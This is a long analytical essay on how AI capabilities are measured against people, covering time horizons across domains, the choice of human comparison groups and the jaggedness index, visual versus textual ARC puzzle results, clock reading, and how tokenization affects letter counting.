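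Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So human time predicts average success well, but a lot of unevenness remains among individual tasks.

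### Time horizons across domains

Even if human time predicted a model's results within every domain, it might not predict them across domains. Suppose a model's horizon is 100 minutes in mathematics and 2 minutes in operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, and in both domains its odds of failure rise by a factor of 1.82 each time task length doubles (the average METR found on its own tasks). The model then solves about 65% of 50-minute mathematics problems but only 23% of 8-minute computer tasks. Someone who pooled the two domains would see it fail more often at the shorter tasks, even though human time predicts its results perfectly within each domain.

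The invented horizons are close to measured ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used nine existing benchmarks to compare horizons in different fields. Science questions, mathematics contests and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind.

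The ratio is less certain than the existence of a gap. There were few computer-use benchmarks, and for one of them, OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it had to assume how quickly success falls with task length. METR also estimated how long many of the tasks take humans, in some cases from one researcher's experience of similar problems. Part of the gap may come from the interface, since OSWorld's creators found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined. But METR doubted that this would explain the poor results on WebArena, a benchmark that gives agents the text structure of web pages.

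Comparing horizons also assumes that a minute of human work means the same thing in every domain. A sceptic could say that people are simply quick with a mouse, and rescale time separately in each domain until the horizons matched, but this wouldn't remove a reversal. Epoch AI reports that people completed about 73% of OSWorld tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, when the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. The systems did worse than people however time is scaled, which is a reversal if the same systems beat the same people at mathematics.

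In some domains, human time is the wrong measure. METR found that the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it, perhaps because a longer video doesn't require more steps, so it excluded video from its main comparison. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the relationship between human time and model performance faded as models approached the maximum score, because the best models did almost as well on questions that took people a long time as on quick ones.

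If every domain improved at the same rate, the ratios between their horizons would stay constant. In METR's data, some of these ratios appear to be growing. The horizon for a mock mathematics contest doubled about every 3 months, while the one for Tesla's driving software doubled about every 20 months. At those rates, the ratio between them would grow more than tenfold in a year. However, the driving figures come mostly from drivers' own reports. METR also thinks that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the figures likely understate the best AI driving.

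The horizons are now out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its software tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that horizons for cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat that trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI also estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's software tasks. Both estimates use horizons measured at 80% reliability instead of 50%.

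These updates cover software and cybersecurity, neighbouring fields where AI is strong, so they don't show whether computer use has caught up. METR still refers readers to its 2025 comparison and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

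## Which people are the models being compared with?

A reversal requires the same comparison group on both tests, but "human level" refers to whoever took a particular test. On some benchmarks that means crowd workers paid a few dollars, and on others scientists with doctorates or students who qualified for a national competition. Some benchmarks count a task as solvable by humans if a couple of people on a panel solved it, rather than using anyone's individual score.

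The choice of group makes a large difference on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. People who had a doctorate in the relevant field, or were studying for one, averaged 65%. Skilled people from other fields averaged 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. A model that scored 50% would be well below the first group and well above the second. AI companies usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of questions selected because the experts got them right and most of the others got them wrong, so the experts' score on it partly reflects that selection.

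The table below compares the human baselines for GPQA Diamond and five other benchmarks. AIME and ARC-AGI-1 are from the worked example of the jaggedness index, J. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. The details for the ARC tests come from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

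| Benchmark | Who took part | Pay, time and tools | What the human figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Two experts per question, with a doctorate in its field or studying for one | A fee, with bonuses for right answers | An average, on questions chosen partly because experts got them right |
| AIME 2025 | Thousands of high-school students who qualified through an earlier contest | No pay; three hours for 15 problems, without a calculator | An average: 6.24 out of 15 |
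| ARC-AGI-1 | 946 online crowd workers, about ten per puzzle | $10 for five puzzles and a possible $1 bonus; three attempts, no time limit per puzzle | An average: 64.2% (at least one person solved 98.8%) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 people from varied occupations | $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 per correct task | A count of tasks that at least two people solved: 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten people per environment | No training on the tasks; each person saw the environment for the first time | A count of environments that at least two people solved: 100% |
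| GDPval | Experienced professionals from 44 occupations | About seven hours for an average task | How often other professionals prefer the model's work to a professional's |

Even within the ARC family, participants' pay varied widely. LeGris and colleagues' participants took 29 minutes on average, so their basic pay came to about $21 an hour. The participants in *ARC-AGI-2* earned $77 to $100 an hour before any bonuses. If the two groups performed differently, motivation could explain some of the difference.

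On ARC-AGI-1, 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. This shows that very few of them are impossible, but it doesn't measure how well any particular person did. Suppose ten people try each environment in a test like ARC-AGI-3, and each of them has a 30% chance of solving it. About 85% of the environments will then have at least two solvers. The real participants may well have done better, since six or more people solved many of the environments. But *ARC-AGI-3* also sent any environment that failed the two-person check back to its developer, which guarantees a human score of 100% however the average person performed. Comparing a model's score with that 100% exaggerates the gap between the model and a typical person.

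### Faults in claims of superhuman performance

The most detailed criticism of human baselines concerns an earlier generation of systems. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined language-understanding tests on which machines had apparently overtaken people. On one of these, SuperGLUE, the best systems, most of them specialised for the tasks, beat the human baseline on six of the ten tasks.

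People and machines usually answered different numbers of questions, because people took the full test on only three of the ten tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the systems answered 3,245 questions and people answered 100. People scored 89%, which on 100 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%, so its lead was barely larger than one standard error.

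The benchmarks also combined individual answers into a human score in different ways. One task averaged the scores of separate annotators and got 80%. Another took a majority vote among five people on each question and got 93.6%. Voting gives a group a higher score than its typical member. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller, but a difference of this size could come entirely from using a vote instead of an average.

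Where pay was reported, the people compared with the models earned between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay helps explain why people did so much worse than machines on one reading task. They also found doubtful official answers, which can lower a sensible person's score. They asked 25 people at a conference whether "line" has the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". The official answer is yes, but 14 of the 25 said no.

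Of these faults, low pay and bad answer keys lower the human score, while majority voting raises it. Several of the tasks also raised it by admitting only people who had done well in a practice round. Declerck and colleagues therefore concluded that there was no good evidence that language models were superhuman at these tasks, or that people were still better.

Those leaderboards are no longer current, but the same practices continue. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites that review for several recurring faults: samples too small to give a stable estimate, human tests shortened to save money, and claims that a model is "above human average" without a clear description of the humans' expertise.

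Most benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences, and only 32.4% of them compared models with people. (The appendix counts 305 articles without a human baseline and 146 with one, which is six too many in total, but the proportion is about the same.) The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not represent the tests that get the most publicity. Nobody can calculate a z-score for a task that no people have taken, so any value of J covers only the tasks on which someone has tested people, and there is no reason to think those tasks are typical.

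### How the comparison group changes J

In their worked example, Morris and colleagues compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with contest entrants in mathematics and with crowd workers on puzzles. The table below keeps the model's scores fixed and changes only the people it is compared with. The rows marked "invented" use made-up norms, and the last three use results that LeGris and colleagues measured.

| Human norms | z, mathematics | z, puzzles | J |
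|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| AIME taken by general adults: mean 1, standard deviation 1.5 (invented) | 3.00 | −1.02 | 2.01 |
| ARC-AGI-1 taken by a weaker group: mean 45%, standard deviation 25% (invented) | 1.99 | −0.16 | 1.07 |
| Both invented norms together | 3.00 | −0.16 | 1.58 |
| Crowd workers with two attempts per puzzle instead of three | 1.99 | −0.82 | 1.41 |
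| Crowd workers with one attempt per puzzle | 1.99 | −0.29 | 1.14 |
| Share of puzzles that somebody solved, used as the human mean | 1.99 | −2.54 | 2.26 |

A weaker comparison group can raise or lower J. Comparing Gemini with general adults in its better subject would make that z-score even higher (8.13 without the limit of 3). Comparing it with a weaker group on the puzzles, its worse subject, would bring that score close to average. When both groups are weaker, the two effects mostly cancel.

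J ranges from 1.07 to 2.26 for the same model, depending on which people it is compared with. That spread is about twice the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro in the original example. The number of attempts also matters. The crowd workers averaged 64.2% with three attempts but only 47.8% with one, and they learned after each attempt whether it was right. It is easy to mistakenly compare a model's score on one attempt with people's score on three, which would make the model's weakness on puzzles look worse than it is.

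The published norms for ARC-AGI-1 have another problem. The formula for J requires the spread of scores among people, but the 22.8 points that Morris and colleagues use appears to be the spread among puzzles. LeGris and colleagues calculated the success rate on each puzzle and reported how much those rates varied. Their statistical comparison of the easier and harder puzzle sets also uses the 800 puzzles as data points.

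People seem to have varied more than that. Of those who took the harder set, 33.8% solved every puzzle they tried and 16.7% solved none. Those two groups alone make the standard deviation of individual scores at least 33 points, whatever everyone else scored. With that spread, J would be at most 1.35. But most people saw only five puzzles, so some of the variation is luck, and the right value is probably between 1.35 and 1.50.

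The mistake also affects the plain-language description of the model's result. Morris and colleagues translate Gemini's z-score on the puzzles into roughly the bottom 16% of human performance. But Gemini solved 41% of the puzzles, so it did better than the 16.7% of people who solved none and anyone who solved one or two out of five. It must have beaten more than 16% of these people, though it scored below their average.

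### One group, the same conditions

One remedy is to give every test to the same people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing one kind of sample across ten broad faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The sample would represent the adult population, except that everyone in it would have finished upper secondary school or the equivalent. Participants would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI system. Other researchers calibrate their scales to the population of the whole world.

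Burnell and colleagues propose reporting, for each faculty, the percentage of people that the system outperforms. This percentage can be calculated without assuming that human scores are normally distributed. Calculating it would have revealed the error about the bottom 16%, because the evaluator would have had to count the people the model beat.

Percentiles need many participants, however. In a sample of 15 people, each person accounts for almost seven percentage points, which is too coarse to identify the 99th percentile. Percentiles also obscure differences between high scores. If nearly all adults score 0 or 1 on a mathematics contest, a model that gets 6 problems right and a model that gets 13 right will both outperform almost everyone. The clipped z-score also hides this difference, because both models would score exactly 3 under the invented norms for general adults.

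It is hard to test people and models under the same conditions. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, people solved a practice puzzle, passed a quiz on the instructions and drew their answers with an on-screen editor. One of the AI systems in the comparison received the puzzles as lists of numbers and had to answer in the same form. Neither the people nor the system could have used the other's format comfortably. An evaluator can at least report such a difference, and ideally test whether it affects the results.

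Reporting standards are meant to make such differences visible. STREAM, the standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, covers tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. An evaluator who uses a human baseline has to report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications and how the evaluator recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty
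- any important differences between the human test and the AI test
- how much time they had, how much they used, and which tools were available
- what incentive they had to do well.

An evaluator who has no human baseline has to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts.

The requirement to report uncertainty would prevent many weak claims. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with a fictional example in which 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 68% on that test would be above the expert average, but the evaluator couldn't be confident that it was better than experts in general.

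STREAM only covers what evaluators disclose, so a report could satisfy it completely and still describe a poor baseline. If evaluators published each participant's answers, as Declerck and colleagues recommend, other people could correct some of its flaws. LeGris and colleagues released their participants' answers, so anyone can calculate the correct spread for ARC-AGI-1.

### When experts are the right comparison

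Someone could object that a representative sample of adults is the wrong standard for expert work. A hospital gains very little from learning that a model reads scans better than the average adult, who can't read them. It needs to know how the model compares with a radiologist.

Comparing models with experts is correct when the claim is about a particular job or threat. McCaslin and colleagues prefer expert baselines for chemical and biological risks because people often treat expert-level performance as the sign of a highly capable model. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing models with expert programmers when the concern is cybersecurity. Burnell and colleagues accept that their broad tests of cognition can't replace tests of a system in the setting where people will use it.

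But the experts have to be experts in the task being tested. In the fictional STREAM example, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them. A model that scored 65% on both would be below the microbiologists on the first set and above them on the second, so it would look uneven even though only their scores differ between the two sets.

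The objection is much weaker when the claim is about the shape of a model's profile. If the model is compared with experts in some domains and the general public in others, part of the profile's shape comes from the change in comparison group. Using experts in every domain would be more consistent, and it would suit an employer who can hire a different specialist for each task, but the expert groups would need to be equally selective. The students who qualify for AIME are a small fraction of those who study mathematics, while a baseline of working accountants might include anyone with the job. Many of the simple tasks on which AI failures seem most surprising, such as reading a clock, also have no obvious group of experts to recruit.

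## Do models fail to reason, or fail to read the input?

Each ARC puzzle demonstrates a change with a few pairs of before-and-after grids, and the solver has to apply the same change to a test grid. People usually see the grids in colour, while AI systems usually get them as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour.

*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows one puzzle both as a picture and as numbers. In the picture, a green shape sits in the upper left, and the position of a yellow square in the lower right indicates how far to rotate it. The numerical version of the test grid begins 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 and continues 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, where 3 means green. A reader has to count positions in both rows to work out that the first 3 is directly above the last 3 in the next row. Grids can have up to 900 squares, so counting soon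 becomes unmanageable for people, who would see the shape at once in a picture.

Wang and colleagues suspect that people do well on ARC because the puzzles suit human eyesight, and that models given the pictures fail mainly because they misread them.

### Describing each picture first

Wang and colleagues split the task into two stages to separate reading from reasoning. In the first, a model describes each image, and prompts direct it to things people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. It handles each image separately so that it can't compare them and reveal the rule in its descriptions. In the second, a model receives all the images and their descriptions and solves the puzzle.

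The study used three benchmarks. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and fewer colours than ARC. Bongard-LOGO shows two sets of drawings, and the model must decide which set a new drawing belongs to, based on a concept that all the drawings in only one set share. ACRE shows which combinations of objects light up a board, and the model must say whether a new combination would light it or that the answer is uncertain. The study tested GPT-4o on the first two benchmarks and LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on ACRE.

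| Benchmark and describing model | Score, images alone | Score, with descriptions | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% | 39 → 24 | 5 → 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o | 62% | 73% | 32 → 13 | 6 → 14 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% | 32 → 25 | 6 → 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o | 22% | 82.5% | 32 → 0 | 6 → 9 |

When a model wrote its own descriptions, its score rose by 11 to 12.5 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to better perception, but writing descriptions also lets a model do more computation before it answers. They didn't compare it with writing something equally long that doesn't describe the images. Each ACRE question has three possible answers, so if the scores count individual questions, LLaVA-1.5 rose only to about the level of guessing on that test.

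The last row is much better evidence. LLaVA-1.5 went through both stages whether it or GPT-4o wrote the descriptions, but GPT-4o's descriptions raised its score by another 48 points. GPT-4o scored 93% on ACRE on its own, so good descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o. This means LLaVA-1.5 could do most of the reasoning in ACRE once GPT-4o had described the pictures.

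### How many failures were perceptual?

Wang and colleagues conclude that about 80% of failures come from perception. They read the models' written reasoning for 50 puzzles each from Mini-ARC and ACRE and 100 from Bongard-LOGO. They looked for four kinds of error: misreading the demonstrations, inferring the wrong rule, misreading the test image, and applying the right rule incorrectly. With images alone, 103 of the 120 failures (86%) were perceptual.

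But they assigned each failure to its earliest error, which hides any later ones. A model that mistakes an L-shape for a square has to infer the rule from wrong input, and its failure counts as perceptual even if it would have missed the rule with a perfect description.

The counts in the table show that this happened. When the models used their own descriptions, perception errors fell from 103 to 62 across the three benchmarks, while reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34. So 41 perception errors disappeared, but the models got only 24 more answers right. If the remaining perception errors hid reasoning errors at the same rate, perfect perception would have fixed about half of the original 120 failures, not 80%.

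That estimate is rough, and the proportion differs between benchmarks. On ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions removed all 32 perception errors and exposed only three more reasoning errors. On Mini-ARC, the benchmark most like ARC, they removed 15 perception errors and exposed eight more reasoning errors. Even with the descriptions, GPT-4o failed about 80% of the Mini-ARC puzzles.

Wang and colleagues gave their models pictures, but nearly all ARC evaluations, including the official ones, use numbers. Misreading an image can't explain a low score on the numerical version.

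### The same puzzles as text and as pictures

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats directly. It tested three models from 2025 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the style of ARC, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had one attempt per puzzle. People recruited online had earlier solved 73% of the puzzles on their first attempt, working from pictures.

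| Model, medium reasoning effort | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

o3 was slightly better than people or much worse, depending on the format. Extra reasoning didn't help with pictures, where o3 scored 6.7% at low effort and 5.6% at medium. Access to Python did help, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to measure the grid.

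The image test also required models to write their answers as numbers, while people drew theirs in an editor. The models had to translate every colour into a digit and get the grid size exactly right. One wrong square made the whole answer wrong. A model could therefore understand the puzzle and still fail, so 5.6% is a poor estimate of how much o3 understood.

Formatting errors also lowered Claude's text score without Python, because it often added brackets or commas that the instructions didn't allow. When Beger and colleagues accepted those answers, the score rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, almost level with people's. Accepting misformatted answers didn't change any of the scores on images.

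### Whether the models found the intended rule

A right answer doesn't show how the solver reached it, so Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words, and sorted the rules by hand. They counted a rule as intended if it used the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, and as unintended if it fit the demonstrations in some other way.

In one puzzle, for example, the correct rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Working from text, Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, using their colour numbers to break ties, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

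When o3 solved text puzzles correctly with Python available, 21% of its rules were unintended and another 6% were wrong. Gemini's figures were almost the same, and Claude's added up to 19%. For people, the total was 7%, or 9% excluding the many human rules that the researchers couldn't classify.

This erases o3's lead over people. o3 solved 75.6% of the text puzzles in this condition, but it gave both the right answer and the intended rule on only 55%. People gave both on between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones.

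On pictures, the error is in the opposite direction, because the models often found the intended rule but still produced the wrong grid. The next table counts every intended rule the models found, whether or not the grid was right. The rule figures for text inputs are calculated from percentages published by Beger and colleagues.

| Model, with Python | Right grid, text | Intended rule, text | Right grid, images | Intended rule, images |
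|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were shown as images, Gemini found the intended rule for four times as many as it solved. o3 gave the right answer 46 percentage points more often on text than on images, but found the intended rule only 17 points more often. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's humanlike abstraction on text and understated it on images, and most of the accuracy gap between the formats came from something other than finding the rule.

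Claude is an exception to half of this. Its text accuracy didn't overstate how often it found the intended rule, and the difference between formats shrinks only from 48 points to 43. These figures don't show whether Claude misread the pictures too badly to infer anything from them or was worse at inferring rules from pictures it read correctly.

Sorting rules takes judgment, but four of the researchers agreed about 85% of the time on a sample. The models' stated rules matched their grids in more than 90% of the cases examined, so the rules are a reasonable guide to how the models worked, though not proof. The results are more reliable for the whole set than for any one puzzle. In three repeated runs on a sample of text puzzles, the overall proportions were stable, but a model gave the same type of rule all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles.

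### Does an unintended rule matter?

Beger and colleagues don't treat unintended rules as mistakes. Marking down a right answer only because the method is unfamiliar would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. But a rule that depends on colour numbers doesn't generalise, because renumbering the colours would break it.

In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. They gave both versions to GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, and 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, its scores fell from about 23% with digits to about 15% with symbols.

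Beger and colleagues think training on ARC puzzles overfitted GPT-5.2 to the usual digits. Unfamiliar symbols might also be harder for it to process, as they would be for a person, so some of the drop in its score may not come from shortcuts. GPT-5.2 still kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, which is hard to explain if its success depended mainly on the digits.

People might also take shortcuts if they had to work from numbers, but nobody has tested this, as Beger and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison tests people and models each in their best format. That is reasonable for a claim about abstract reasoning, and Firestone's examples also sometimes used different materials for people and networks. But the comparison doesn't support the claim that models beat people under the same conditions.

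### Reading and reasoning aren't the only places to fail

Beger and colleagues found visual errors, such as a wrong grid size or a misplaced object, in 49% of o3's classifiable answers to puzzles shown as images, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. These results, from newer models, support Wang and colleagues' diagnosis. But a model can also read the puzzle correctly, find the rule and then fail to apply it.

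Results on two ConceptARC concepts suggest that scores can depend on how much of the grid the solver has to reproduce. Given text, o3 solved 80% of the counting puzzles, while people solved 61% from pictures. On puzzles about removing stray squares from a pattern, o3 solved 47% and people solved 89%. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row, whereas a clean-up puzzle requires reproducing almost the entire grid. The human participants' editor had a copy button, so they may have been able to copy the original grid and change a few squares.

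Writing out a large grid is therefore an auxiliary demand that mainly affected the models. The models probably also had trouble with the idea behind the clean-up puzzles, since 52% of their valid rules for those puzzles in text were unintended.

Models also carry out good ideas badly on tasks without pictures. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces a proof checker that overlooks small slips in notation and finds the first substantive error. Frontier models often chose a surprisingly good proof strategy but executed it unreliably. They also wrote steps that they could identify as invalid when shown them in isolation. The settings around a model can also cause what looks like a failure of sight or reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on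 grid-based games to retaining the model's earlier reasoning and compacting its history.

### Clocks and other vision tests in 2026

More recent results come from clock reading, another elementary visual task. When ClockBench launched in September 2025, the best of 11 models read 13.3% of its 180 clocks correctly, compared with 89.1% for a group of five people. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that a year later the leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, scored 66.7%, and the human score was 90.7%. The gap had fallen from 76 points to 24, but the model still misread clocks more than three times as often as people did.

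Frontier models differ widely in how well they read clocks. When GPT-5.4 was reading about half the clocks correctly, Anthropic's Claude read 8.9% correctly, according to the blog Halfbuilt (2026). A profile that used only the best model's score on each test would therefore understate how badly some frontier models read clocks.

ClockBench also tests more than reading two hands. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* explains that a model must decide whether the clock shows a valid time and, if it does, report the hours, minutes and any seconds, date, month and weekday in a set format. A model's score depends a great deal on which dials the test uses. GPT-4o scored 5% on an early version of the ClockBench leaderboard, but The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* cites an earlier study in which it scored 54.8% on a mixture of clocks and gauges.

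That early leaderboard also fits o3's failure to benefit from more reasoning about pictures. The "Thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL read 14.4% of the clocks correctly, while the more direct version read 39.4%. GPT-5 High read 11.1% and GPT-5 Chat 32.8%. The versions may differ in ways besides how much they reason. The 2026 leaders, GPT-5.4 High and GPT-5.6 Sol Max, both use high-effort settings, so reasoning evidently no longer prevents a good score.

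To read a clock, a model has to find the hands, judge where they point, and convert the directions into a time, according to a summary by IPTC (2026), a research centre in Madrid. The newsletter article *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* describes a problem with the second step. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the label, but their accuracy fell sharply when it stopped short, as an hour hand does. The article predicts the same problem with speedometers and pressure gauges. If so, the clock result reflects a general weakness in extending a line rather than a gap in knowledge about time.

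It is less clear how far the recent improvement extends beyond clocks. Illingworth points out that anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like, and thinks turning clock reading into a benchmark drove the progress. Training on such images could have raised models' clock scores without making them better at reading gauges.

The evidence on counting and simple geometry is older. On ConceptARC puzzles shown as images, o3 with Python solved 53% of the counting puzzles, close to the 61% that people solved. It did much worse on spatial relations, solving 20% of the puzzles about above and below (people solved 69%) and 17% of those about inside and outside (people solved 68%). These failure rates include any difficulty with writing out the answer, so they overstate how often o3 misjudged the relation itself. Newer models have probably improved, since the leading ones scored almost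 perfectly on *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes questions about counting objects in pictures.

Models still make many errors on harder visual tasks. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests how well models interpret scientific images, and lets them run code and use tools to inspect the images. The leading model in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of 161 tasks (64%) correctly in all three runs. Models often gave wrong answers even after inspecting an image at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher. The tasks require scientific understanding as well as vision, so not every error is a misreading.

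Models' visual abilities are also uneven. According to R&D World's account of Stanford HAI's 2026 report, top models came within 0.4 percentage points of the best human experts on MMMU, a benchmark of questions about diagrams, charts and tables. A model can apparently match experts on questions about a chart and still misread a clock, perhaps because knowing the subject helps with the chart but not with seeing where an hour hand points.

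### What correcting for vision does to a profile

On ConceptARC, o3's score on text is near human level after adjusting for unintended rules, and this is the better evidence of whether it can find abstract rules. People are far ahead on images, which is the relevant comparison for whether o3 can solve a puzzle someone shows it.

The correction can therefore move a gap from reasoning to vision without removing it. Suppose a model has z-scores of 2.5 in mathematics, −2.5 in reading clocks and −1 on pictured puzzles, which gives a jaggedness index of 2.09. An evaluator then decides that the puzzles should measure only reasoning and presents them as text, and the model's z-score on them rises to 1. The index is still 2.09, because the puzzle score has moved from 1 below the midpoint of the other two scores to 1 above it, and the clock score has not changed.

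With other numbers the index could rise or fall, but the model's best and worst scores would still be five standard deviations apart. The correction is still worth making, because otherwise the index would include the same visual weakness twice, once in the clock score and once in the picture-puzzle score, where it is labeled as reasoning. If an evaluator made the correction and also left clocks out of the profile, the index would be only 0.75, even though the model still couldn't read a clock.

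## How far do tokens explain failures at spelling, counting and arithmetic?

Models can misread text as well as pictures, because they rarely receive it letter by letter. Software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into chunks, or tokens, which can hide the letters a model needs for spelling or counting.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters (or the bytes that encode them), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats this until it has as many tokens as the designers want. Suppose the sample is just "the then that", ignoring spaces. The most common pair is "t" and "h", which occurs three times, so "th" becomes a token. The most common pair is then "th" and "e", so "the" becomes a token too. After these two merges, the tokenizer would split "then" into "the" and "n", and "that"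 into "th", "a" and "t".

Tokens save computation. GPT-4o has about 200,000 of them (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025, *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*). It can write "The capital of Spain is Madrid" in 6 predictions instead of the 25 it would need letter by letter.

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", as Rabe, Clymo and Dong show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026). The model receives a number for each token, and the number for "berry" carries no information about its letters. To count the r's, the model must have learned during training that "str" has one, "aw" has none and "berry" has two, and it must then add them up. It also has to learn many spellings several times, because capital letters and leading spaces change the tokens. The word "apple" appears in GPT-4's vocabulary in 11 forms.

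The standard explanation for failures at letter counting is that models receive tokens instead of individual letters. If that is the whole explanation, errors should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word, and they should mostly disappear when the input presents each letter separately.

### Do errors follow the tokens?

The *CharBench* benchmark (Uzan and Pinter, 2026; first posted August 2025) tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on strings of 4 to 10 characters. The models had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't spell the word out first.

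| Task | Example | GPT-4o | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 89.5% | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Find a letter's first position, counting from 0 | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 64.7% | 43.6% |
| Find a letter's last position, counting from 0 | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 63.1% | 32.4% |

When models counted how often a single letter occurred in a word, their accuracy fell as the number of occurrences rose, with an average correlation of −0.31. The correlation between accuracy and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05. Both figures are hard to interpret, but they seem to count against the standard explanation that tokenization causes these errors.

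Some of the −0.31 could come from a tendency to guess low, because a model that answered "1" to every question would be right when a letter occurred once and wrong when it occurred more often. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" and scored close to chance. Uzan and Pinter's models also tended to undercount.

The number of tokens in a word is a poor measure of how much the tokenizer hides its letters. Longer words are harder and usually have more tokens, but among words of the same length, those with more tokens have shorter tokens, which should make the letters easier to recover. These two effects could cancel out.

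*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) helps separate the effect of token size from that of familiarity by comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers pack about 3.2 characters into each token of English but only 1.9 into each token of a random string. If familiarity were what mattered, English would be easier. Of 197 comparisons across six tasks and eight open models, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Token size therefore seems to matter, although most comparisons showed no clear effect.

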